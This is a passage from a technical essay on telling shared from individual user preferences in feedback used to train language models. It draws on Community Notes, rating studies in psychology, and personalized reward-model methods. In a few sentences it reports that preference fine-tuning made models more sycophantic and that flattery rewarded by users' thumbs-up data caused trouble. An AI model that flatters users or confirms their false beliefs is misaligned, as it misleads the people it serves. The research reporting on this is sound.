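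Independent evidence that the notes improved is also weak. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared notes from before and after X changed the rule in 2022. Ten outside evaluators gave the later notes a higher average score, 28.8 against 15.5, but with only 80 notes from each period, the difference could easily be due to chance. Fewer notes also received a verdict under the new rule.

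Low coverage remains the most common complaint about Community Notes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that only around 10% of notes ever appear and that 30.2% of those later vanish. Many accurate notes on political subjects never win support from both sides. Organised voting may remove others. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that lost its "helpful" status about a day after its critics asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down.

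A different problem arises when people disagree along more than one dimension. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two dimensions of opinion instead of one. The first was left against right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Adding the second dimension improved the model's predictions of ratings not used to fit it. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should have shown them. But a model with one dimension can't represent the fact that people on one side of the second divide found them useful.

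This could do more harm in countries with several overlapping divisions. In *Community Notes*, an opinion written for Meta, the Oversight Board warns that majority groups might agree on a misleading note about a minority. If the algorithm has learned some other division, such as support for rival football stars, it could wrongly count their agreement as agreement across the divide that matters.

### Which preferences may be individual

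Community Notes can show no note when the camps disagree. A chatbot has to answer every prompt, but it can give different users different answers, so it can use the individual preferences that Community Notes sets aside. A developer could require agreement across viewpoints before feedback changes the model for everyone, and use the remaining feedback to adjust answers only for the people who gave it. The developer would then have to decide which preferences a user's own version may follow.

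*Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models should learn individual preferences instead of aggregated ones, mainly because training on the aggregate serves an "average user" who may not exist. It accepts that personalization brings serious risks, including manipulation, filter bubbles and locking people into their present values.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, likewise accept that people can legitimately disagree about values as well as conversational style. They propose three tiers of control, in which national and international rules set the outer limits, organisations set narrower ones, and users choose freely within them. These limits are "shared" in the fourth sense, because no amount of feedback from a user can move them.

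The two positions are compatible for most everyday preferences. A user who wants short, informal answers harms nobody by getting them. The harder cases involve preferences that work against the user's own interests or someone else's, such as a wish to have a false belief confirmed. A system that follows individual preferences will grant this wish, and in the PRISM-X experiment, preference fine-tuning made models more sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues have the stronger argument in these cases, but their framework depends on governments and companies choosing good limits, and a government could use the outer tier to suppress criticism of itself.

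In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both the benefits of personalization and a resulting loss of safety. They compared eight ways of predicting individual preferences on three datasets, mostly using reward models built on a seven-billion-parameter language model.

| Dataset | Whose preferences | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users opposed the majority |
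|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Six simulated users with opposed tastes | 100% | 98% |
| TL;DR | Five people judging summaries | 49% | 27% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models acting as users | 87% | 16% |

Personalization helped most when users strongly disagreed, and accuracy then differed between methods by up to 36%. But on the TL;DR dataset, nearly all the methods performed alike. Training a separate reward model for each user worked well, and a method that combined each user's data with everyone else's improved on it by up to 6%.

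The average hid large differences between users. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. The pooled reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, while a separate model preserved them. The combined method was best on average but preserved them only partly, because learning from other users also pulls the estimate of an unusual user's preferences towards theirs.

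To measure how much personalization reduces safety, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that had already learned to judge safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' preferences. With the two simulated datasets, it predicted those preferences better, but its scores on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. With TL;DR, these scores hardly changed.

The TL;DR result suggests that further training alone doesn't cause the loss. But the datasets differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the users' tastes conflicted with safety or the new data contained too few safety examples. The simulated users were also perfectly consistent, unlike real people, and the tests were on reward models, not finished chatbots. Even so, a developer has good reason to keep safety in a separate component that an individual's feedback can't alter.

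### Bad majorities and minorities with a point

A preference can be shared and still be bad. If nearly everyone enjoys flattery, averaging ratings, following the majority and looking for agreement across groups will all favour it. This may partly explain OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up data. More feedback would only strengthen the evidence that people like flattery, so the developer has to judge separately whether it is good for them.

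The reverse mistake is to treat a minority's justified complaint as a matter of taste. Suppose four users in ten mark down answers that contain tables. They may find tables ugly, or they may use screen readers that handle tables badly. Either reason would produce the same ratings and the same individual parts, so the developer has to ask users why they object. If the problem is the screen readers, a sensible remedy is a rule for everyone, such as offering a plain-text version to anyone who needs it, even though most users will never want one.

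Personalization protects a minority only after the system has identified its members. A chatbot could learn that a particular student wants to hear about Pell Grants, but the next low-income student arrives with no history and gets the shared default. That student may never find out that the grants exist, and so can't complain that the chatbot didn't mention them.

Rewarding agreement can make minority views harder to see. In September 2022, X began to give raters credit for matching a note's eventual verdict, and new contributors needed enough credit before they could write notes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that raters on the minority side then moved towards the centre, and their average distance from it fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Their share of ratings on controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. X relaxed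 its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, so the new incentive may not fully explain these changes.

Bertani and colleagues also found that raters became less polarized in the months after X adopted the new algorithm, and they suggest that people had begun to judge notes across political lines. Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret a similar change after the later reform as minority raters hiding their disagreement. Either process would draw the estimated viewpoints together, so a developer can't assume from this convergence that users have come to agree.

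Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how consistent they are, given their estimated viewpoint, instead of by how often they match the verdict. Someone who reliably disagrees with the majority then keeps their influence. On later Community Notes data, this cut the median error in predicting ratings by 28% and the mean error by 6%. These figures don't show whether the method selects more accurate notes. A rater who reliably supports false notes would also keep their influence.

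## Collecting feedback from which the two can be told apart

A rater who disagrees with the majority may hold a different view or may be clicking carelessly, and one rating per answer is not enough to tell which. No later calculation can fully correct for this, so the developer has to plan for it when deciding whose feedback to collect and on which answers.

Each user needs a stable identifier, because otherwise nine ratings from one person look like ratings from nine people. Several users have to judge the same answers to show which preferences they share. Some users have to judge the same answers twice, so that lasting tastes can be separated from noise. The answers must also differ noticeably in ways that people disagree about, because a choice between answers of 50 and 52 words cannot reveal a taste for brevity.

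### Why one rating per answer is not enough

Suppose three users rate a short and a long answer from 0 to 10. The last two columns give two possible results if they rate both answers again a week later.

| User | First ratings (short, long) | Second ratings if the differences are taste | Second ratings if they are noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8, 4 | 8, 4 | 6, 6 |
| Ben | 7, 5 | 7, 5 | 8, 4 |
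| Cleo | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 7, 5 |

The short answer averages 7 and the long one 5 in every column, so the shared part is the same throughout. Each user's own average is 6, so no user rates more harshly than another. In the first ratings, Ana scores the short answer one point above its average and the long one a point below, while Cleo does the opposite. Only the second ratings can show whether these differences reflect taste or noise. Half the average squared difference between a user's two ratings of the same answer estimates the noise variance. This estimate is 0 in the taste column and 1 in the noise column.

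Recruiting more users for a single round wouldn't help separate taste from accident, since each new rating reflects an unknown amount of both. The developer can partly separate the two by assuming that a user's taste for brevity carries over between answers, so that the user's ratings of other short answers serve as rough repeats. Any part of the user's taste unrelated to length then counts as noise.

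Preference pairs have the same problem. Suppose users choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time. Every user could have a 60% chance of picking A, or 60% of users could always pick A and the rest always pick B. In both cases, two randomly chosen users agree 52% of the time. The difference appears when the same user sees the pair again, because users who waver repeat their choice 52% of the time, while users with fixed tastes always repeat it.

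### How psychologists divide a rating

Psychologists who study beauty use repeated ratings to measure how much of it is in the eye of the beholder. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, then do it again a week later. They split the variance of the ratings into components. These are the main ones for the women who rated by their own taste:

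| Source of variance | What it corresponds to | Paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Shared part | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Rater × item | Individual part | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| Rater | Scoring habit or general liking | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Residual | Noise | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The item component is large when some paintings please nearly everyone more than others do. The interaction between rater and item is large when different people consistently like different paintings. Hönekopp, who introduced this method for facial attractiveness, summarised the two in a "beholder index", the individual share of all stable taste:

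$$b = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}\times\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}\times\text{item}}+\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}$$

The index is 0.74 for the paintings and 0.36 for the faces. It leaves out the rater component, because a rater who gives everything high marks may like art more than others do or may just tend to give higher numbers. Hönekopp's second version adds this component to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which raises the results to 0.79 and 0.44.

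With only one round of ratings, the interaction could not have been separated from the residual. About a third of the apparent differences in taste for paintings, and about two fifths of those for faces, would then have been noise.

Leder and colleagues asked the other women to rate each item as people in general would. The index fell to 0.68 for paintings and 0.27 for faces. The wording of the question therefore affects the split between shared and individual preferences, and a platform that asks "Which answer is better?" may partly be collecting users' guesses about what other people prefer.

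A simpler check compares how well raters agree with each other and with themselves. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, asked ten students per trait to rate 200 faces twice. For gender (how masculine or feminine an unfamiliar face looked), the average correlation between two raters was 0.79, close to the 0.87 between a rater's own first and second ratings. For dominance, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.62. Raters can't be expected to agree with each other more than with themselves, so noise explains much of the low agreement on dominance, and private taste explains much of the rest. The beholder index, which estimates how much of raters' consistent judgement is private rather than shared, was 0.21 for gender and 0.55 for dominance.

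The students gave both sets of ratings in one sitting, so a mood that lasted an hour would have counted as individual taste. Leder and colleagues avoided this by leaving a week between the two sets.

Kramer and colleagues also warn against Cronbach's alpha, which researchers usually report as evidence of agreement. It measures the reliability of the average rating, so it rises with the number of raters even if they agree no better. A developer can therefore have a very reliable average score for an answer that people disagree about. With eighty raters, alpha reaches 0.90 even if the typical correlation between two of them is only 0.10. In the study, ten raters reached an alpha of 0.48 when judging how much each face resembled their own mother or father, on which they had no reason to agree.

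The measured split between shared and individual preferences also depends on which items people rate. In two experiments with 993 people, Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, found that the shared part of age and health ratings shrank when the speakers covered a narrower range of ages. Likewise, when people rate a model's answers, the shared part will look small if the answers are all of similar quality, and the individual part will look small if they all have the same style.

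### Two datasets of judgements on language models

PRISM and Community Alignment both record who made each judgement, but they differ in most other respects. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment and compares it with PRISM.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603, from five countries |
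| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Opening answers | Independent samples from 21 models | Three contrasting answers and one default answer |
| Written reasons | Per conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

In PRISM, only one person judged each prompt. If that person disliked a long answer, the developer has to rely on other people's ratings of similar answers to tell whether it was bad. Community Alignment includes prompts that many people judged, so the developer can see disagreement directly. But it wasn't designed to have the same person repeat a rating, so the developer can't directly measure how much of that disagreement would recur if the same people rated again.

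Community Alignment uses contrasting answers because language models tend to produce similar ones. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious user has to pick one of them, and the dataset doesn't record that they would have preferred a religious reply.

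The team surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each participant chose among answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected some of the answers to express opposite values, such as traditional versus secular, or security versus self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. In English, 21 language models nearly always gave secular, self-expressive answers, which only 41% of people preferred.

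The usual way to get varied answers is to sample a model several times with some randomness in its word choice. On average, only 15% of these sets of four answers included a traditional one. Changing the amount of randomness did not reliably help, since a model can word the same values in many ways. Asking one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. With an AI judge supplying the preferences, models trained on such sets also learned the intended values much better.

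Contrasting answers make individual tastes look more important than they are in ordinary use, where a model's answers differ less. Similarly, a wider range of ages enlarged the shared part in the voice experiments. A developer can use contrasting answers to learn what a user likes, but should estimate the typical size of individual differences from answers the product would really show.

A smaller dataset comes closer to the psychologists' design. In Peng, Bigham and Wu's *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 20 people judged the same 600 pairs of app screens generated by language models. On average, two participants agreed on 62% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Thirteen of them later rejudged the 106 pairs that had divided the group most evenly, and kept 92.7% of their choices. This suggests that much of the disagreement was taste, but participants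 could see their earlier choices, which probably encouraged them to repeat those choices.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Some raters may have no preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check for this before combining or personalizing anything. They propose four checks:

- Temporal consistency: does the rater judge the same item similarly at different times?
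- Framing consistency: does the judgement survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- Order consistency: does it survive swapping the two answers?
- Cross-item consistency: does the rater take a coherent position across items that involve the same value?

Failing the first check suggests a "non-attitude", the survey researchers' term for an answer from someone with no opinion. Failing the second suggests that the rater made up a preference on the spot from whatever stood out. Raters who pass all four may still have understood the question differently. For example, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently.

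In PRISM, the team found 44 cases in which a person scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The team judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes. Because the team looked only at inconsistent cases, these examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Its two estimates for near-identical material in PRISM differ widely, at 19.9% and 54.9% of pairs.

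A user can also have a real preference and still choose inconsistently. A user who favours the short necklace answer by 0.8 points picks it 69% of the time, so two choices by that user match only 57% of the time, and the user would look unreliable on a single repeat.

The paper's most striking result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. An appendix lists 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted and 11 when only the other half did. It doesn't give the total needed to check the percentage, or the number of verdicts a random half would have changed.

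The filter also defines "consistent" unusually, as giving similar scores to prompts within a theme, such as privacy, and it uses no repeated ratings. For each rater, it divides the variance of their scores within a theme by the variance expected if the same number of prompts were drawn at random from everything that person rated. Someone who gives every privacy prompt a 60 and every child-harm prompt a 95 gets a ratio of 0. Someone who separates mild from serious prompts within each theme can get a ratio near 1 and look inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores next week.

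Such a filter could remove raters who hold a real minority view. Raters in the less consistent half scored prompts 13 points lower on average, so dropping them makes the verdicts stricter. They may be careless, or they may think many privacy questions are harmless and a few are not. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, race, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, which is some evidence that the filter doesn't single out a demographic group. But people with an unusual view of harm needn't share any of these traits, and the analysis covered only 97 raters. The paper leaves open whether filtering improves the resulting reward models.

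A true repeat test is safer, because a rater with unusual but stable opinions passes it, but the choice of measure still matters. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared across visual domains*, excluded people whose first and second ratings had a correlation below 0.5. This makes sense in a study of taste, but someone who finds all the answers about equally good will also have a low correlation, because only noise separates their scores. Removing such people would make users' tastes look stronger than they are in the population. The average size of the change between the two ratings is a fairer measure of carelessness.

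### How varied the users need to be

A sample of consistent users can still be uninformative if they all want the same mix of things. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies how much variety a learner needs. In Kang's model, a shared network turns each answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x,a)$, and each user has a list of weights $\lambda_i$ on those features. The user's score for the answer is

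$$r_i(x,a) = \lambda_i \cdot \phi(x,a)$$

The learner has to infer both the features and the weights from users' choices. Suppose the features are length and formality, and every user gives length twice the weight of formality. Their choices then depend only on twice the length score plus the formality score. If the learner overestimates an answer's length by one point and underestimates its formality by two, every user's total stays the same, so the learner can't detect the mistake from their choices.

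Kang's diversity condition requires users' weights, taken together, to cover every direction in which an error about the features could change some user's best answer. The condition holds if the average of $\lambda_i\lambda_i^\top$ over users has full rank, which means that every combination of features matters to at least one user.

The theorem concerns regret, the gap between the scores of a user's best answer and the answer the learner ranks highest, added up over all rounds. If the condition holds, regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the learning runs, for a simple learner that refits its model after every choice and favours the answers it currently rates highest. If the condition fails, then for every learner in a broad class there is some set of preferences for which regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

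The proof assumes a finite set of known users with fixed tastes, who arrive at random with random prompts and always answer. It also assumes that each user's best answer beats the rest by some minimum margin, and that the candidate models form a closed and bounded set.

These last two assumptions seem to leave no case in which the negative half of the theorem applies. An error that changes nobody's scores also changes nobody's best answer, so it causes no regret. A harmful error would have to barely change the scores and still change a recommendation, and a minimum margin over a closed and bounded set appears to rule this out when the score changes are arbitrarily small. Kang's own result for fixed datasets gets its fast learning rate from these assumptions without the diversity condition.

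The theorem is more useful as a guide to how much feedback the learner needs. When users are alike, a wrong model and the right one predict nearly the same choices, so telling them apart takes more. Learning from similar users also leaves the developer unprepared for new users, whom the theorem doesn't cover. In the example, the first person who cares about formality but not length would get bad recommendations.

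Kang's simulations fit the positive half. With ten varied users, regret grew early and then nearly stopped growing. But all the online runs used one highly diverse problem, so they don't show what happens with similar users. Every comparison also included an answer picked uniformly at random, which few commercial chatbots would show.

### What goes wrong in live logs

Several of Kang's assumptions don't hold in ordinary use. Users choose their own prompts, so taste gets mixed up with subject matter. A programmer who asks for one-line commands will reward short answers, and a student who asks for essay feedback will reward long ones. They might agree completely if they saw the same prompts, but in a log where their prompts never overlap, they will appear to have opposite tastes.

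Users also decide whether to leave feedback. Suppose 1,000 users receive a long answer, and 800 like it. If 2% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied ones rate it, the developer sees 16 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. The feedback is 71% negative although 80% of users liked the answer, and collecting ten times as much feedback in the same way would not change that percentage. Users who never rate answers have no influence on the model's estimate of shared preferences, and the model has no feedback from which to learn their individual ones.

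The third distortion comes from the model, which mostly shows users the kinds of answers it already tends to give. Zhang, Milli and colleagues' figures suggest that the choice can be narrow even when users see four answers, and most chatbot replies are shown one at a time.

Developers can correct for this only if they sometimes show other answers and record how likely each one was to appear. If 5% of users receive a long answer at random, each of their ratings can be counted twenty times to estimate what all users would think of it. Weighting cannot make up for missing ratings of an answer that nobody saw. Weighting also works for missing feedback if developers ask a random sample of users for their opinion and record who declines.

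### A minimum design

The cheapest way to meet all these requirements is to combine a panel of users with a small random sample of live traffic. As an illustration, 300 users could each make 60 comparisons in two sessions a week apart:

1. The developer invites users at random and gives each a lasting pseudonymous identifier.
2. Each user judges 30 pairs from a common pool of 300, so about 30 people judge every pair. Most pairs contrast on a known dimension such as length or formality, and the rest contain answers that the product would normally give.
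3. In the second session, each user judges 10 of those pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. Half of these repeats swap the order of the answers, to separate a habit of choosing the first one from other noise.
4. Each user makes the other 20 comparisons on prompts of their own, which keeps the data close to real use.
5. Users explain some of their choices, especially on divided pairs, since ratings alone don't show the reasons behind them.
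6. In live use, the developer shows a small random share of users an alternative answer, asks a random sample for feedback, and logs the display probabilities and the refusals.

The repeats make up a sixth of the panel's 18,000 judgements. Bignardi and colleagues re-analysed ratings that another team had collected from twins, in which the share of repeats was somewhat higher, at 15 out of 65 for abstract images. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only 5–8% of items but want at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which implies roughly 190 to 400 ratings from each person. That is feasible for paid annotators but not for most users. Even the median rater in Community Alignment, who made 67 comparisons, would have repeated only three to five of them at a rate of 5–8%.

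A panel of this size can therefore measure noise well for the population but not for each person. If three quarters of repeated choices match, 3,000 repeats are enough to estimate that rate to within about two percentage points, as long as users don't differ too much in consistency. Ten repeats from one user give a margin of error of about 27 points either way, which is too wide to tell a careless rater from a careful one.

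## Building a reward model with a shared part and a user part

A developer who knows which user gave each rating, and has several users' ratings of the same answers, can fit a model that stores shared and individual preferences separately. Most such designs for language models derive from one that Netflix Prize contestants used to predict film ratings. The contest data contained more than 100 million ratings from 480,189 customers, but about 99% of the possible customer-film pairs had no rating.

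### The Netflix Prize model

Koren and colleagues predict user $i$'s rating of film $j$ as

$$\hat r_{ij} = \mu + b_j + a_i + q_j \cdot p_i$$

This model has the same form as the Community Notes model. It adds together an overall mean $\mu$, the film's distance $b_j$ above or below that mean, the user's tendency $a_i$ to score high or low, and a product that represents taste. The product now covers several dimensions instead of one. The list $q_j$ describes the film along these dimensions, and $p_i$ records how much the user likes each one. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

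For Joe, the critical user, and *Titanic*, the first three terms gave 3.9 stars. Suppose the model has two dimensions, romance and spectacle, and *Titanic* scores 1.0 on romance and 0.8 on spectacle. Joe's tastes are −1.2 for romance and 0.5 for spectacle. The last term is (−1.2 × 1.0) + (0.5 × 0.8) = −0.8, so the prediction falls to 3.1. If Joe gives the film 3 stars, the prediction is off by only 0.1, which the model treats as noise.

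As before, $\mu + b_j$ is the shared part and the product is the individual part. The film description $q_j$ is also the same for all users, but it describes the film's traits, such as *Titanic* being romantic, and not whether users like romance. The product is purely individual only if users' tastes average zero. If most people like spectacle, some of the product is the same for everyone and belongs in $b_j$.

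The fit again minimises squared errors plus a penalty. One method fixes the films' numbers and solves for the users', then fixes the users' numbers and solves for the films', and repeats. The meanings of the dimensions are not specified in advance.

A user with no ratings has no known habit or taste, so the model predicts 4.2 for *Titanic* and gives every new user the same ranking of films. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes a version that leaves out the product term, and therefore individual taste, but adjusts for time and for how many ratings a user gave that day. Its typical error was 0.928 stars, compared with 0.951 for Netflix's own recommender. Koren points out that such a model can't personalize recommendations, however accurate it is. A developer therefore can't take good predictions as evidence that a model has learned individual preferences.

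### Scoring answers that nobody has rated

The Netflix model can predict only that a new film is probably average, because it learns $b_j$ and $q_j$ from ratings of that film. A chatbot writes a new answer almost every time, so a reward model has to compute an answer's description from its text.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from a pretrained reward model that converts a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$ into a list of 4,096 numbers, $e(x,a)$. LoRe leaves that model unchanged and learns a matrix $A$ that reduces the list to a few scores. Each score comes from a "basis function", and user $i$'s reward is a weighted sum of the scores, as in Kang's model:

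$$r_i(x,a) = w_i \cdot A\,e(x,a)$$

Suppose two basis functions happen to measure brevity and formality. A short, casual answer scores 2 and −1 on them, and a long, formal answer scores −1 and 2. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives the short answer a reward of 1.1 and the long one −0.1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this user picks the short answer 77% of the time.

All users share the matrix, so each user adds only a few numbers. With five basis functions and 1,000 users, LoRe learns 25,480 numbers, compared with about 4.1 million if each user had a separate scoring layer.

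LoRe averages the prediction loss within each user before summing across users. A user with 500 comparisons therefore has no more influence on the basis functions than a user with five, which limits how much the individual preferences of heavy raters leak into the shared part. But this also gives a user who made five careless comparisons as much weight as one who made 500 careful ones.

For a new user, LoRe freezes the matrix and fits only the weights. Before the first comparison, every set of weights fits equally well, so the developer has to supply a default, such as the average of existing users' weights.

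*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sum in its method, PReF, but allows negative weights. Because both the basis functions and the weights are unknown at first, training can settle on a poor solution that depends on its random starting point. To find a better starting point, PReF arranges the data in a table of users and answer pairs and extracts the table's main patterns. This requires several people to have judged the same pairs. PRISM has no such overlap, so the team used language models to simulate users and supply 50 judgements per prompt.

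PReF learns a new user's weights from 10 to 20 comparisons, each chosen because the system's prediction of the user's answer is uncertain. In one test, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In another test, after 15 comparisons each, 28 volunteers preferred personalized answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). This result is more impressive because the basis functions came entirely from simulated users, but the sample was small.

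### Shrinking towards the wrong place

PReF also penalizes large user weights, which keeps a few noisy comparisons from producing extreme estimates. However, the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. When all of a user's weights are zero, every answer gets the same score, so a newcomer is initially modeled as having no preferences, even about things that nearly everyone wants.

Suppose the average user has a weight of 2 on brevity, and a new user's first comparisons suggest a weight of 3. If the penalty moves the estimate halfway to zero, the result is 1.5, so the system treats a user who likes brevity more than average as if they liked it less than average. Moving the estimate halfway to the population average instead would give 2.5.

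The underlying problem is that one list of weights holds both what a user shares with everyone and what is particular to them. The developer can subtract the average user's weights afterwards, but the penalty has already distorted the estimates. A design that shares structure deeper in the network can have the same weakness. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each user's adjustment to the reward model as a shared matrix times a matrix of the user's own. If all users want shorter answers than the original model favoured, that preference can end up in every user's own matrix.

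### A population term with deviations

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, avoids this by keeping the population term $\bar w$ apart from each user's deviation $\delta_i$:

$$r_i(x,a) = e(x,a)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_i)$$

The columns of $V$ are the basis functions. Multiplying out gives a shared score, $e^\top V\bar w$, which corresponds to $m$, and an individual score, $e^\top V\delta_i$, which corresponds to $d_i$. This is close to a random-effects model, and Liu and colleagues call random-effects models of paired comparisons a natural tool for feedback from people who disagree.

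As with $m$ and $d_i$, the equation alone doesn't settle the split. The method's two penalties do:

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\delta}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert V\delta_i\rVert^2$$

For any given set of predictions for the $N$ users, the total penalty is smallest when

$$V\bar w = \frac{\lambda_\delta}{\lambda_{\text{pop}}+\lambda_\delta}\times \text{the average of } V(\bar w+\delta_i) \text{ over users}$$

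In one set of experiments, Eldagla and colleagues set the deviation penalty to 10 and the population penalty to 0.01. The population term then contains 99.9% of the average, and the deviations average almost exactly zero, as the convention for $d_i$ requires. With equal penalties, the deviations would contain half of what all users have in common, and removing them would halve every difference between the shared scores.

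A new user starts with a deviation of zero and gets the shared score. As the user's comparisons arrive, the developer can freeze $V$ and $\bar w$ and fit only the deviation, while the penalty pulls the user's score towards the shared one. This is the same kind of shrinkage as in the insurers' formula. On PRISM and Community Alignment, however, the fitted deviations did not reliably improve predictions.

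Unlike LoRe, the method counts every comparison equally, so users influence the shared term in proportion to how much feedback they give. An explicit population term makes leakage easier to see but doesn't prevent it. The equation also allows averaging the loss within each user first, as LoRe does.

### A generic user inside the language model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, skip the separate reward model. Their design, P-RLHF, gives each user an embedding that it places before the prompt, where the language model processes it like extra words. User $i$'s embedding is

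$$e_i = e_0 + o_i$$

where $e_0$ is a generic embedding and $o_i$ is the user's offset. A version for large populations instead builds each embedding from a small set of shared ones, as LoRe does with basis functions.

P-RLHF trains on each preference pair in two ways, once with the user's identity and once with the identity removed. The total loss is

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{user}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{generic}}$$

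The model would never be trained with the generic embedding alone if $\alpha$ were 1, and it would learn nothing about individuals if $\alpha$ were 0. Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their experiments on summaries and on simulated users with opposed tastes.

In the summary experiment, Li and colleagues took ten annotators from the TL;DR dataset and replaced their real choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three. Li and colleagues consider this correct, because under the Bradley–Terry model perfectly consistent choices imply an infinite difference in score. The result does show that the offsets captured the simulated preferences. But a real person who always picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary, so a personalized model needs some limit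 on how far it extrapolates.

With the generic embedding, the model wrote long summaries much like those from ordinary DPO. A new user who prefers short summaries therefore gets the long ones that most users prefer, as with any pooled model.

The sum $e_0 + o_i$ is also less similar to $m + d_i$ than it looks. The language model processes the embedding through many nonlinear layers, so adding an offset to the input doesn't add a fixed amount to an answer's score. Even if the offsets averaged zero across users, their effects on the scores might not.

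### A written description of the user

PLUS, from Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, replaces the numbers with text. One language model reads a user's past conversations and writes a summary $z_i$. A reward model then scores each answer in the light of the summary:

$$r_i(x,a) = r(x,a \mid z_i)$$

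Training alternates between the two models. The reward model learns to predict the user's choice from the summary. The summarizer gets a higher reward when its summary raises the probability that the reward model assigns to the user's actual choice, so it learns to include whatever helps predict that choice.

This training matters because an ordinary summary can leave out the preference that distinguishes one user from another. In a simulated dataset, half the users wanted to hear about cats and half about dogs. Before training, one summary described the user as preferring short, factual information, but after training it described the user as interested in cats.

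Text summaries also worked for preferences that were not in the training data. When new users cared about birds or rabbits instead, PLUS correctly predicted 94% of their choices. The same reward model design with an untrained summarizer predicted 86%, and a method that encodes each user as 512 numbers did no better than chance. However, a choice between two kinds of pet is a very simple preference.

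Real people's preferences were harder to predict. On PRISM, PLUS reached 62.9% on new conversations with users from its training data, against 59.8% for a pooled reward model, and it performed poorly on users it had not trained on. For 308 new users, a judge still preferred GPT-4o's answers when they were written with a summary 72% of the time. The users never rated these answers themselves. The judge was a reward model that relied on their survey responses, so the figure shows agreement with what they said they wanted.

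PLUS uses one network to model both what everyone wants and what the user's summary implies, rather than having a separate shared part. The summarizer has no input for a new user with no conversations.

### Basis functions are not values

It is tempting to look at the basis functions in LoRe, PReF or Reward Basis Decomposition and call one "brevity" and another "formality". If the weights can take any sign and size, the data can't support such labels. For any invertible matrix $R$,

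$$V\bar w = (VR)(R^{-1}\bar w)$$

and the same holds for each user's deviation. Mixing the basis functions and unmixing the weights leaves every score as it was.

Suppose one user's reward is 2 × brevity + 1 × formality. We can replace the two basis functions with their sum and their difference:

| | Weights on brevity and formality | Weights on their sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| User who wants short, fairly formal answers | 2, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 |
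| User who wants short, casual answers | 1, −1 | 0, 1 |

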